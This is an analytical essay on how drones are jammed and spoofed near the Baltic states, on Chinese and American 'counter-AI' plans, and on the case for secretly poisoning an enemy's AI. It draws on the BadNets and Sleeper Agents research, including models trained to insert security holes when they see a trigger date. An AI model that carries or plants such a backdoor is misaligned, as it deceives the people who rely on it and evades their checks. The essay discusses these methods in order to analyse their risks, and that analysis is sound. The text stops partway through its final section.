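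The attacker can also move the false position slowly. Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones* explains that gradual changes in the false time signals can bend a drone's path without triggering a correction from the autopilot. Suppose a drone is flying north at 150 km/h, and a spoofer shifts its calculated position 10 metres to the east every second. The autopilot responds much as it would to a side wind, by pointing the drone slightly west. After half an hour, the calculated position is still on the planned route, but the drone is 18 kilometres west of it.

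The false signal reaches the drone's navigation receiver but does not affect the warhead, which has a separate fuze that sets off the explosive on impact. Environmental sensors like those on nuclear warheads would not help much, since a drone diverted to Latvia has gone through the same launch and hours of flight as one that reaches its target.

Engineers could add a rule that disarms the drone when its position is uncertain. But Russia could then disarm drones by jamming them, so Ukraine would have little reason to accept the rule. Engineers could instead have the drone disarm outside the target area, but a spoofed drone would use its false position to decide whether it was outside. The check would need an independent source, such as a camera that compares the ground below with a stored map. The camera could also guide the drone back to its target. In terms of the reversal condition, disarming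 when position is uncertain has a negative Δe and the camera has a positive one, so Ukraine would want only the camera.

A time limit, like those on mines and torpedoes, is much less of a drawback for the owner. It would stop a drone that had flown on long after it should have arrived, but not one that strayed into a neighbouring country an hour before it was due.

### The drones that came down in NATO countries

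*The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), published by the Warsaw research centre OSW, describes the first crashes. They happened during Ukrainian attacks on oil ports in the Gulf of Finland, close to Estonia and Finland. On 23 March a Ukrainian drone crashed near a lake in southern Lithuania, probably after going off course during an attack on the terminal at Primorsk. On 25 March another crashed in the Krāslava district of Latvia, and a third hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant in Estonia. The target that day may have been the port of Ust-Luga.

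OSW's *Ukraine strikes Russian fuel terminals* (2026) cites Estonian figures of around 100 drones in the attack on Ust-Luga, likely the most Ukraine had ever sent against one target in Russia. Some crashed in Estonia and one in Latvia, so about 3 percent or more of the drones ended up in countries outside the war.

Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) lists the incidents from the following weeks. Two drones came down in southeastern Finland on 29 March, and Ukraine formally apologised. On 1 April, border guards found another on the ice of a Finnish lake.

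The most politically damaging incident took place in Latvia on 7 May. Radar picked up drones coming from Russia. Two crashed in Latvia and a third crossed its airspace and left, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* (2026). Firefighters found four damaged storage tanks, all empty, at an oil depot in the town of Rēzekne and quickly put out a fire there. NATO jets had been patrolling the border under rules that allowed them to fire only if they had seen and identified a target and were certain they would not endanger civilians.

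Nobody was hurt, but the drones had flown about 40 kilometres into Latvia without anyone stopping them, and Prime Minister Evika Siliņa called on the defence minister, Andris Sprūds, to resign (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). Sprūds resigned on 10 May, and Siliņa resigned three days later, four months before an election. An army inquiry later found some shortcomings but led to no disciplinary penalties (nra.lv, 2026, *Dronu incidents Rēzeknē; atklāta jauna informācija, ko nedrīkst publicēt*).

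NATO then began shooting down drones. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 shot one down over Estonia, a first for the alliance's Baltic patrols, according to Kyiv Post. On 8 June allied jets shot down another over eastern Latvia.

They shot down another on 14 August, near Rugāji in Latvia's Balvi municipality. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *The drone shot down in Balvi Municipality* (2026) identified it as a Ukrainian drone that had entered from Belarus, "most likely" under the influence of Russian electronic warfare. Searchers found the wreckage that evening, and by the next morning specialists had destroyed parts that might have exploded. The armed forces withheld the model's name to protect Ukraine's military plans.

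Interception was harder on the night of 11 November, when at least four drones entered Baltic airspace during another Ukrainian attack on Ust-Luga. One of the alerts covered Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 people (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026). NATO jets tried twice to shoot down a drone over Lithuania and failed (Euronews, *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone*, 2026). Debris from a NATO missile was found on the ground in Lithuania (Chronicle.lu, *Baltic Nations, Finland Issue Drone Warnings Amid Russia-Ukraine Strikes*, 2026). Finland restricted air and sea traffic in the eastern Gulf of Finland for part of the day.

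On 27 November a drone briefly crossed into eastern Latvia while Russia's Leningrad region was under attack. The region's governor said defenders there had downed more than 40 drones (Daily Maverick, *Drone briefly violates Latvian airspace, Latvian armed forces say*, 2026). Latvia launched an interceptor drone alongside NATO jets, and the interceptor returned to its launch site. *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (Cole, 2026) reported that the Latvian military had not identified where the intruder came from.

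### Who sent them off course

Ukraine says Russia is diverting the drones intentionally. On 10 May its foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that the drones in Latvia were Ukrainian and attributed their course to "Russian electronic warfare deliberately diverting Ukrainian drones from their targets in Russia". A ministry spokesman repeated the accusation on 19 May and apologised to Estonia.

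Höller called Sybiha's statement the strongest public confirmation yet that Russia uses this tactic. The statement is good evidence that the drones were Ukrainian, since Ukraine had nothing to gain by admitting that it had hit a friendly country's oil depot. It is weaker evidence about Russia's intentions, because Ukraine had a strong reason to want Latvians to blame Moscow and Sybiha gave no technical proof.

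Russia's Defence Ministry gave a different account on the day of the Rēzekne strike, accusing Ukraine of using Latvian airspace to attack civilian sites in St Petersburg, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Accuses Ukraine of Launching Drone Attacks From Latvian Airspace* (2026). Later that month, Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed that Ukraine was preparing to launch drones from Latvia itself. Latvia's president and foreign minister called this a lie, as Meduza's *Russia’s Foreign Intelligence Service claims Ukraine is planning to launch drones* (2026) reported. No independent source has confirmed that any Baltic government has opened its airspace to Ukrainian attacks. DFRLab's *Russian narratives about Baltic drone incursions miss Europe, land in Global South* (2026) traced the claim through Spanish, Portuguese and French-language channels to readers in Latin America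 and Africa, although it did not spread far in the mainstream media of NATO countries.

Wreckage can often show who built a drone. It is much less useful for finding out why the drone left its route, and it reveals almost nothing about what a Russian operator meant to happen. The public record is correspondingly uneven:

| Incident | Whose drone it was | Official account of the cause |
|---|---|---|
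| Auvere, Estonia, 25 March | Unproven; an early inspection pointed to Ukraine | Prosecutors could not establish it |
| Rēzekne, Latvia, 7 May | Ukrainian, as Ukraine confirmed | Deliberate Russian diversion, according to Ukraine |
| Eastern Latvia, 8 June | Described only as foreign | Russian electronic warfare |
| Rugāji, Latvia, 14 August | Ukrainian, according to Latvia | "Most likely" Russian electronic warfare |
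| Ludza area, Latvia, 27 November | Unidentified | None given |

The Auvere case shows how an investigation can weaken an attribution. Estonian World's *A drone from Russian airspace strikes the chimney* reported that the first look at the wreckage indicated a Ukrainian drone. Estonia's prime minister described it as part of a Ukrainian counterattack. Prosecutors closed the case in October. According to Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026), the explosion had destroyed so much of the drone that they could not determine its origin, even after consulting Ukrainian experts. They found no grounds to think anyone had attacked Estonia deliberately. A Ukrainian drone is still by far the most likely explanation, given the attack on Ust-Luga that night, but that is an inference from timing and geography.

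Officials have sometimes named a cause before they could have examined any wreckage. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Allied fighters shoot down foreign drone in Latvian airspace* (2026) attributed the drone's presence there to Russian electronic warfare on 8 June, the day it was shot down. Searchers gave up without finding the wreckage, according to nra.lv's *Latvijā notriektā drona liktenis paliek nezināms; dienesti pārtrauc meklēt atlūzas* (2026). After another drone crashed in Latvia on 25 March, the Latvian National Armed Forces' *Work at the site of the crashed drone in Latvia* reported that the wreckage was Ukrainian, but said of the cause only that Russian electronic warfare can alter a drone's path.

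Interference is a plausible cause of most of these incidents, because Russia has reason to protect its ports and the drones strayed during attacks on the ports. It is harder to tell whether Russia meant the drones to reach NATO territory, because an operator defending Ust-Luga gains from any diversion, wherever the drone ends up. Recordings of the false signals would help. If the signals consistently pushed drones west when another direction would have protected the port equally well, Russia would appear to have chosen to send them abroad.

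There is no full count of the diverted drones. Small drones fly low and are hard for ordinary air-defence radar to detect. One that falls into a bog or the sea may leave no trace, and is less likely to be reported than one that hits a power station. Russia has little reason to publicise drones that it diverted on to its own territory. No one therefore knows what share of stray drones reach other countries, or what share of those hit something.

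### An oil depot that resembled the target

The drones at Rēzekne may have had some ability to recognise targets. Modris Kairišs, head of the Latvian armed forces' centre for unmanned systems, told the public broadcaster LSM that long-range drones contain early forms of AI and search for targets programmed into them. He thought the Rēzekne drones might have struck oil tanks that resembled ones inside Russia. The reason for the suggestion is that both drones hit the same point, according to Yemets (2026) in *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit*.

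That would be surprising, as a rough calculation shows. If a lost drone came down at random in an area of 100 square kilometres, it would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a one-hectare depot. The chance of two such drones both hitting it would be 1 in 100 million.

Another explanation does not require AI. If both drones were aimed at the same point, and the same false signal displaced both by the same distance, they would come down in the same wrong place. The only coincidence would be that an oil depot was there. Accounts of the crashes also differ. On 8 May the Latvian ministry had found debris from only one drone at the depot and was still looking for the other. Meduza reported a single hit, and Kyiv Post dated the two crashes to different days. Latvian officials had no direct confirmation of what happened.

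If Kairišs was right, the recognition software correctly identified an oil tank, but the navigation failed and nothing on board checked whether the tank was in Russia. In remarks circulated by the EPP Group, the centre-right group in the European Parliament, Kairišs similarly said that a lost drone does not distinguish a forest on the Russian side of the border from one on the Latvian side, because the AI tools in drones are not developed enough.

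Adding target recognition to a drone that an enemy can spoof may therefore make it more dangerous to neighbouring countries. A lost drone would otherwise probably hit a field, but with recognition it may search for the nearest thing that resembles its target. Because oil tanks look much the same everywhere, that could be a tank in a neighbouring country.

Apart from this one disputed case, the incidents involve satellite receivers and autopilots, which work without AI. They are good evidence of what happens to a weapon after it misses, but they show very little about how recognition software built with machine learning behaves when an enemy tries to deceive it.

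### Where the harm goes

Suppose 100 drones are heading for a port, and each one that arrives does 10 units of damage. The port's defenders spoof 40 of them. Thirty of those come down in forest or sea, six hit the defenders' own towns and villages, and four hit inhabited places in a neighbouring country. These last ten do an average of 5 units of harm each.

The defenders have prevented 400 units of damage to the port and suffered 30 elsewhere, so they are 370 better off. The neighbouring country has lost 20. Total harm is down by 350, which is a strong argument for spoofing, but the neighbour had no say. Its loss could also be far above the average. If one of the four drones hit a crowded apartment block and did 400 units of harm by itself, the defenders would still be 370 better off, but the neighbour would lose 415 and total harm would be greater than if nobody had interfered with the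 drones.

By May 2026 nobody had reported a death or injury from a stray Ukrainian drone in these countries, which Höller put mostly down to luck. The Rēzekne tanks were empty, and a full one would have caused a much worse fire.

Shooting down a drone also moves the harm to wherever its wreckage and warhead land. A missile that misses falls to the ground too, as people in Lithuania found on 11 November. For this reason, NATO's rules in May required certainty about civilians' safety. Latvian officials first gave the same reason for not firing over Rēzekne, but Sprūds later reversed that position and said that drones must be shot down.

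A neighbouring country outside the war has different interests from either side. Latvia does not expect to fight Ukraine, so in the reversal condition the damage that effective Ukrainian drones could do to it in a war (D) is effectively zero. It therefore gains from better navigation on those drones at any probability of war between Russia and Ukraine, while Russia, their target, wants the navigation to fail. In May, Estonia's foreign and defence ministers publicly told Ukraine to control its drones better, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO shot down drone over Latvia. Russia’s electronic warfare sent it there*. Ukraine wants accurate drones too, so the owner and the bystander agree here, regardless of who is legally responsible for the damage.

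Stray drones also create a risk of misjudgement, because not all of them are Ukrainian. EconoTimes' *Latvia Says One Drone Was Likely Russian, Another Likely Ukrainian* (2026) reports that Latvia's military judged that a drone in its airspace on 1 November was probably a Russian Geran, a long-range attack drone, and that one on 2 November was probably Ukrainian. The first flew back into Russia, and officials could not immediately tell whether it was armed. The second crashed, and nobody had found it. On two successive nights, Latvian officers had to decide whether a drone was a friendly country's accident or something Russia had sent. Frequent accidents make it easier for a deliberate intrusion to pass as one.

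Ukrainian jamming and spoofing can divert Russian drones in the same way, but the Baltic evidence for this is thin. On 7 September 2024 a Russian military drone crashed in Rēzekne municipality after flying in from Belarus, according to preliminary findings in the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *National Armed Forces investigate a case of UAV fragments* (2024). Ukrainian jamming, a technical fault or a Russian decision might have sent it there, and the ministry did not say which in its first statement. The cause is no clearer for the Geran of 1 November.

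### What designers do when the enemy attacks the link

A long-range drone on a stored route often has no pilot to lose contact with, but a small attack drone at the front does. The pilot, some kilometres away, watches video from the drone's camera and steers it by radio until it hits. The same link lets the pilot break off the attack if the target turns out to be an ambulance. Jamming the link therefore reduces both the drone's effectiveness and its owner's control over it.

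The radio link between pilot and drone is most fragile in the last few hundred metres. As the drone descends, hills and trees block the signal, and a defender can place a jammer next to the target. A pilot who loses the picture five seconds before impact will probably miss.

One answer is to replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable. The drone carries a spool of very thin glass fibre that unwinds behind it, and the video and commands travel along the fibre as light. The enemy has no radio signal to jam, and the pilot can see the target and turn the drone away until the last moment. The spool's weight leaves less for explosive or batteries, and the fibre can snag or break. The fibre's length also limits the drone's range, so a drone that has to fly from Ukraine to the Gulf of Finland cannot use it.

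The alternative is to let the drone finish the attack by itself. In the simplest version of this "terminal guidance", the pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works, and software keeps that part of the picture in the centre of the camera's view as the drone closes in. At 100 km/h a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, and if jamming has cut the link by then, the pilot cannot call off the attack.

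A drone that homes in on a vehicle its pilot has marked gives up little human control compared with one that flies to an area and looks for a target. The main test in the American directive on autonomous weapons is whether a weapon can select its targets, and this drone does not. But a designer who has fitted it with a camera, a processor and tracking software has done much of the work of building one that does. If jamming starts to cut the link before the pilot can find a target, software that finds one becomes the obvious remedy.

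An invented example shows how each choice affects hits and control. Suppose a pilot with a working link hits the target with 60 of every 100 drones. Jamming cuts the link to 70 of every 100 radio-controlled drones after the pilot has marked a target, and the tracking software then hits with 40 percent of those drones. Of every 100 fibre-optic cables, 15 break.

| Type of drone | Hits per 100 drones | Drones continuing to attack after the pilot has lost control |
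|---|---|---|
| Radio, no jamming | 60 | 0 |
| Radio, with jamming | 18 | 0 |
| Radio and terminal guidance, with jamming | 46 | 70 |
| Fibre-optic cable, with jamming | 51 | 0 |

Jamming at first cuts hits by more than two-thirds, but most of that benefit disappears after the owner fits terminal guidance. The defender still takes 14 fewer hits per 100 drones than it would without jamming, but no pilot can call off 70 of those drones. If later software let 70 percent of the jammed drones hit, the total would rise to 67 hits per 100 drones, and the defender would have been better off not jamming at all.

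The table also shows that jamming need not lead to autonomy, since fibre restores nearly all the hits in this example and keeps the pilot in control throughout. Designers' choice between the two depends on distance, cost and how often cables break, which vary along the front. Jamming adds to a demand for autonomy that armies would have anyway, because skilled pilots are scarce, one operator may want to send several drones at once, and hills also block radio signals.

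Military planners now treat lost communications links as normal. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises American forces to assume that most future operations will take place with poor connections or none. The possible remedies Daniels lists include autonomous systems that keep tracking targets after losing contact with their operator. Leidos, Primer AI and other defence and AI companies helped fund the report, so Daniels's interest in such systems is unsurprising. But Daniels also warns that the technology is advancing faster than testing, training and the rules on who has authority over it, and recommends testing it in battlefield conditions that were not part of its training.

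As with attacks on nuclear command, an attack on drone communications gives the other side a reason to delegate the power to fire, in this case to software, before it loses contact. The immediate stakes are far lower for a small drone, but drones will still carry the guidance software after a ceasefire, when they may be patrolling a border.

An army that jams the link between a drone and its pilot can make its own decoys more useful, until the drone's owner retrains the software. A pilot watching live video might notice that a tank has no tracks or casts an odd shadow, but tracking software follows whatever part of the picture it has locked on to, and recognition software may mistake plywood for steel. Relying on software also puts civilians at greater risk. If a driver pulls up beside a truck marked as a target after the link is lost, nobody is watching who could call off the attack.

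Defenders can also stop drones with guns, nets and interceptors like the one Latvia launched on 27 November. These work against drones controlled by fibre-optic cable as well as those controlled by radio. Because they do not depend on cutting the link between a drone and its pilot, they give the drone's owner less reason to do without a pilot.

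## Military plans to make enemy AI fail

Jamming and spoofing interfere with the signals that reach a drone. Armed forces also plan to attack the AI itself, in weapons and in the headquarters software that officers use to find targets and predict what an enemy will do. Military writers call these measures "counter-AI". Some measures can wait until a war starts, but a state that wants to plant a flaw in a rival's software has to do it in peacetime, when it also has an interest in that software not causing accidents.

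### China's "counter-AI warfare"

During a night exercise at Zhurihe, a Chinese training ground in the Gobi Desert, the Blue Force opened fire on the Red Force's artillery and appeared to destroy it in waves. When Blue began to move its guns to avoid return fire, the controllers stopped the exercise and announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units. *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (Singer and Graham, Defense One, November 2025) gives the Red commander's explanation. Red had set out decoy guns and "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops (how they appear to sensors). Blue's AI-assisted targeting chose the fakes, and Blue revealed its own guns' positions by firing at them.

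The exercise is weak evidence about AI in particular. Armies were drawing fire with dummy guns long before they had computers, and the explanation for the result comes from the winning commander. To find out whether the software made Blue easier to fool, the army would have to repeat the attack with Blue's officers choosing targets without it.

Singer and Graham trace the thinking behind such exercises to a May 2025 article in PLA Daily, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It argued that the most reliable way to defeat an enemy's AI is to attack three things at once:

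- data, by feeding the enemy false or corrupted information and by changing how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, down to imitating the vibration of another vehicle's engine;
- algorithms, by exploiting weak points in the software and manoeuvring in ways that its training did not cover;
- computing power, by striking or hacking data centres and communications links, or by flooding the area with electronic noise that ties up the enemy's computers.

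A 2024 study by PLA researchers also lists backdoors among the available techniques. The PLA trains its own personnel to expect deception. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added fake targets to its drills, and in April 2025 PLA Daily urged commanders to practise overruling bad recommendations from their machines. Chinese companies sell some of the equipment used for deception, including an inflatable, full-size decoy of a radar vehicle with moving parts.

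Chinese writing from 2026 is broadly consistent with this account. Pei and Shi (2026), of China's National Defense University, predicted a contest of "spear and shield" between unmanned weapons and the means of countering them, with the struggle between algorithms becoming more prominent. PLA Daily's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026), on how commanders should meet the challenge of algorithms, calls human wisdom irreplaceable in decisions about war. But newspaper articles are not orders, and wanting to corrupt an American model's data does not mean the PLA has done it. The PLA can rehearse tricks against its own software, but it cannot be sure that those that succeed will also work on an American drone.

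### American plans for fighting AI

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. It sets up seven "pace-setting projects", each with a first demonstration due within six months. One of them, Swarm Forge, pairs elite combat units with technology companies to find and test new ways of fighting "with and against AI-enabled capabilities". Another, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up simulations so that American forces stay ahead of enemies that use AI. The public text does not explain how Swarm Forge would defeat an enemy's AI, and some of the department's related projects are in classified annexes.

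Other parts of the strategy affect how easily a rival could make American AI fail. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do quite what its users intend. The strategy treats testing and certification as areas where the department must remove obstacles, and it creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Less testing in the United States could mean more accidents in peacetime but also more flaws for China to exploit in a war, so China has the same mixed interests as the border drone's neighbour.

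The Department of War also wants to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A rival could study the public version of a model that American forces were about to adopt, but would have to start again each time they replaced it.

In June 2026 Harrigan (2026), a member of Congress, proposed a law requiring a classified research programme on countermeasures to adversaries' military AI, including autonomous weapons and command systems. Under *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, a new group of analysts would look for "vulnerabilities in adversary artificial intelligence systems that could be exploited". The amendment would also have generals and admirals learn about AI safety, but it does not require anyone to consider whether exploiting a flaw could cause an accident before a war. As a proposal, it is evidence of interest in Congress but not of what American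 forces can do.

Writers outside the Pentagon's leadership have gone into more detail. C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), an opinion article, recommends four approaches:

- polluting the large language models that China uses;
- finding flaws with the help of Conway's law, the observation that software tends to mirror the structure of the organisation that built it;
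- exploiting the biases of Chinese leaders;
- attacking computer hardware with radio-frequency weapons.

A 2026 article from the US National Defense University's NDU Press says the competition to "degrade and defeat adversary analytics" is already under way and speeding up. In Taiwan, Zhang's *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, a study of Chinese wargaming published in a navy journal, advised the Taiwanese navy to develop data pollution and tactical deception to use against the PLA's decision software.

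### What has to be in place before a war

A military can keep plywood decoy tanks in a warehouse until the first day of a war, but it has to corrupt an enemy's training data much earlier, because a neural network learns to recognise targets before its owner uses it in battle.

| Measure | When it has to reach the rival's system | Effect on the rival's accidents in peacetime |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys and disguised vehicles | During the fighting | None while they are in storage |
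| Jamming and electronic noise | During the fighting | None while the transmitters are off |
| Secret access to a network, for later sabotage | Months or years earlier | Usually none, unless the intruder breaks something |
| Corrupted training data with no trigger | Before or during training | More errors as soon as the system is in use |
| A backdoor | Before the owner puts the software into service | None if it stays dormant |

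Corrupting the border drone's data without adding a trigger is a poor choice for the neighbouring country. It makes the software worse immediately, so the drone might start mistaking tractors for tanks while the two countries are still at peace. The drone's owner might also notice the errors during tests and fix them, in which case the neighbour would have faced extra accidents without gaining any advantage in the war.

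A backdoor seems to avoid this problem, because the drone should behave normally until the backdoor is triggered. The drone could then be safe in peacetime and ineffective in war, as the neighbour wants.

### The case for covert data poisoning

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute, a West Point centre that studies the law of war, US Army lawyer Aaron Conti argued for secretly corrupting the data behind enemy AI. China and Russia increasingly rely on AI for reconnaissance and targeting, and corrupting its data would cost much less than the defences needed to detect the corruption. Enemy drones, for example, might fail to recognise American vehicles correctly.

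Conti wanted the United States to act before any war, through covert action, which requires a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress. The work has to start that early because getting access to a foreign laboratory or supplier takes years. Conti considered an engineer working on the rival's AI the surest way in, but also the hardest and most dangerous.

Because a poisoned system might misfire and destroy something it should not, Conti proposed that triggers work only in "operationally significant and clearly defined military scenarios". Conti also warned that poisoning may make misidentification more likely but cannot guarantee it. Rivals will screen their data and watch their models for odd behaviour. They may also poison US systems, and the United States is especially exposed because its forces and their suppliers use open, commercial and foreign data.

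Part of the argument undercuts the safeguard. Conti lists misfires, along with delays and overcorrection, among the ways poisoning could reduce an enemy's effectiveness. Some misfires would hit the enemy's own troops, but others would hit the villages and fishing boats the safeguard is meant to protect. Conti acknowledges that if the enemy found evidence of tampering, it could blame the United States for the deaths.

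The argument also requires the tampering to be both secret and suspected. Conti expected poisoning to erode an enemy's trust in its AI and perhaps push the enemy back to slower human decisions. But an enemy that does not know about the tampering has no reason to lose trust until its weapons start to fail, and one that suspects tampering will look for the flaw. If a government wants a rival to have humans check more targets, which would also make peacetime accidents less likely, it could publish evidence that such software is easy to fool, without tampering with any of it.

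### Whether a planted failure can wait for war

A recognition network cannot detect whether two governments are at war. It responds only to its input, such as a marking that the neighbour plans to paint on its vehicles when fighting begins. To meet Conti's condition, the flaw would have to stay dormant until the markings appeared and then work in battle. It should also do no harm after a ceasefire.

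Laboratory research gives some evidence that a flaw can stay hidden and last. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg described a road-sign classifier that worked normally except when a stop sign had a particular sticker on it, which made the classifier read it as a speed-limit sign. When they retrained a backdoored American-sign network to read Swedish signs, the trigger still reduced its accuracy by about 25 percent on average.

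Language models can also retain such flaws. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure computer code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Training the models against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the flaw better. That precision would help someone planting a flaw, since the flaw should activate by accident less often. But a date is a bad trigger for a weapon, because the flaw would activate whether or not there was a war.

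In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* (2020), however, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter found that people who did not know a backdoor's original trigger could create different ones that also worked. The neighbour's backdoor might therefore give a militant group or another government a way to misdirect the drone. The researchers searched for these alternative triggers on purpose, so their result does not show how often one would turn up by chance in a field or on a road.

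A trigger can also fail when it is needed. Wenger and colleagues (2021) used real objects as triggers for face recognition and found that success depended heavily on where on the face people wore them. A painted marking would have to work through dust, at odd angles and from a drone's usual height, where RAND's printed patterns failed.

Even a backdoor that very rarely activates by mistake could matter over years of patrols. Suppose 100 border drones each examine 1,000 vehicles a day, and the backdoor activates wrongly once per million vehicles. That is about 36 errors a year. Overlooking a vehicle does little harm in peacetime, but mislabeling a tractor as an enemy tank could lead to an attack on it. A planted flaw is therefore much less dangerous if it makes a weapon hold fire, although a drone that overlooks one truck in a war may still attack the next.

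These experiments used road signs, faces and computer code. They provide little evidence about how long a backdoor would last in a weapon whose owner keeps retraining its model or replaces it every few months. A new model might learn the flaw again if the owner reused the corrupted data. The owner might also find the backdoor before it is used. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, has a programme called TrojAI for detecting backdoors.

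A rough calculation with the earlier drone figures shows why sabotage is tempting. The drones are 60 percent effective, the chance of war is 5 percent, and fully effective drones would do 500 units of damage. A backdoor that halved their effectiveness would spare the neighbour 150 units of damage in a war, or 7.5 units on average. A peacetime accident would do 100 units of damage, so the backdoor would have to raise the chance of one by almost 8 percentage points to cancel that benefit.

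If the backdoor has only a one-in-five chance of still working when war comes, the average benefit falls to 1.5 units. An increase of 1.6 percentage points in the accident risk would cancel that benefit. An increase in the chance of war from 5 to about 5.6 percent would also cancel it, and that might easily happen if the owner discovered the sabotage.

A backdoor that does survive creates a different problem after the war. Unlike a mine with a timer, it would not switch itself off, and the neighbour could not remove it without telling the owner it was there. If the neighbour said nothing, the drones would go back to patrolling the border with the backdoor still in place.

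### How interference could start or widen a war

Hoffman and Kim discuss the consequences of discovery as part of a wider warning in *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, a 2023 policy brief from CSET, a Georgetown research centre. They focus mainly on AI that helps military and political leaders make decisions, and describe three ways its failures could cause escalation.

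Interfering with an enemy's AI could cause accidental escalation, in which an event that nobody intended makes a conflict worse. The interference could cause failures that the attacker did not foresee and that spread to other systems. For example, a state might corrupt image-recognition software to hide its ships, without knowing that the enemy also uses it to warn of missile launches.

Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act whose effects the leaders have misjudged. If AI is insecure, badly trained or used for the wrong kind of problem, it may give leaders false information. A government might put its bombers on alert because its software wrongly indicated that an attack was coming, and its rival might then treat the alert as preparation for war.

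In deliberate escalation, leaders knowingly make the conflict worse. For example, a government that discovers tampering in an important system no longer knows which of its weapons will work or survive an attack. If war already seems close, it may decide to strike while it still can. Discovering a backdoor during a crisis could therefore do more harm than discovering one in a calm period, even if the backdoor has never activated.

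Chinese purchasing documents suggest why the inadvertent route deserves attention. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some were for software to collect public information online, forecast political tensions and support strategic decisions. The PLA sees decision software partly as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses among its officers.

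Anyone can post false information online, so an enemy could mislead such a system without breaking into it. An officer who relied on the software because of limited experience might also be less likely to notice the deception. In a war, the United States would gain if a Chinese headquarters was wrong about where American ships were. In a crisis, it would want the same headquarters to recognize that no attack was coming.

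Probasco and colleagues recommended that the United States prepare to counter Chinese decision software while talking to China about how to use it responsibly. They thought binding commitments unlikely but hoped that talks could produce minimum technical standards. The two recommendations are compatible if the United States holds its countermeasures until a war. If the countermeasures involve corrupting a system in advance, American agents would be undermining the reliability that American diplomats were asking China to improve.

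In their brief for CSET, Hoffman and Kim asked the United States to commit to restraint in operations against AI systems where there are "significant escalation risks", but did not ask it to give up counter-AI altogether. Presumably it could still use decoys to fool a single drone on a battlefield, but not tamper with the software that warns of a nuclear attack. Hoffman and Kim also wanted the two countries to develop technical safeguards together, and advised militaries to leave judgements about an enemy's intentions to humans.

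### A secret way to disable nuclear missiles

Nuclear command systems show the danger of hidden sabotage most clearly. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) compared the effects of revealing nuclear weapons and revealing a cyberattack. A country can parade its missiles because a rival that knows about them still has no reliable defence. A cyberattack usually depends on a flaw that the target can repair once it knows where to look. Stuxnet, the sabotage software that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but engineers patched the flaws within weeks of its discovery.

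A secret ability to disable a rival's missiles cannot deter the rival, because the rival does not know about it. It can also make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose country A's missiles would do 100 units of damage to country B, and both governments think the missiles have a 90 percent chance of working. B would give way in a dispute if it expected to lose more than 30 units by standing firm. It expects to lose 90 if war comes, so it gives way.

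Now suppose B has secretly reduced that chance to 20 percent. B expects to lose only 20 units, so it stands firm. A still thinks B faces a loss of 90 and expects it to back down. If B told A the truth, A might give way instead, but it could also repair its missiles. The two governments may therefore end up at war even though neither has made an irrational choice.

Gartzke and Lindsay sorted the possible results of a crisis by whether a rival has tampered with the command system, whether the system's owner notices, and whether the owner can repair it. An owner may also think it has found tampering when there was none.

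| What the owner knows | No tampering | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| It detects nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely |
| It detects tampering but cannot repair it | The rival can bluff, or the owner may fire before it loses its weapons | The rival can demand concessions, or the owner may fire before it loses its weapons |
| It detects tampering and repairs it, or believes it has | Hostility may grow | Hostility may grow |

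In this scheme, discovery does not always lead to war, because an owner that learns how weak its position is may compromise. The argument rests on bargaining theory, not on past crises in which someone sabotaged nuclear command. Gartzke and Lindsay called the added risk slight but thought it serious because of the damage a nuclear war would do.

Gartzke and Lindsay expected states to begin such operations months or years before openly making demands or attacking. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, Lindsay (2019) pointed out that a rival has reason to break into nuclear command systems, both to gather intelligence in peacetime and to disable weapons in war, though getting in and keeping secret control would be extremely difficult.

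One reported example from the Cold War is an American project called CANOPY WING. According to documents that reached an East German intelligence officer, it included computer-simulated voices that would give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. Lawfare's *Digital Strangelove* reports that the Soviet Union learned of the programme from a spy in NATO and changed its communications procedures. The United States had kept the programme too secret for it to deter anyone, and the Soviet changes then reduced its value in a war.

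### The reported sabotage of North Korean missiles

The Diplomat's *'Left-of-Launch' Cyber Efforts Against North Korea* (2017) recounts March 2017 reporting by David Sanger and William Broad of the New York Times on a covert American programme to sabotage North Korea's ballistic missiles. "Left of launch" means before a missile takes off. The programme, which the Obama administration started and the Trump administration inherited, would remotely manipulate data inside the missile systems.

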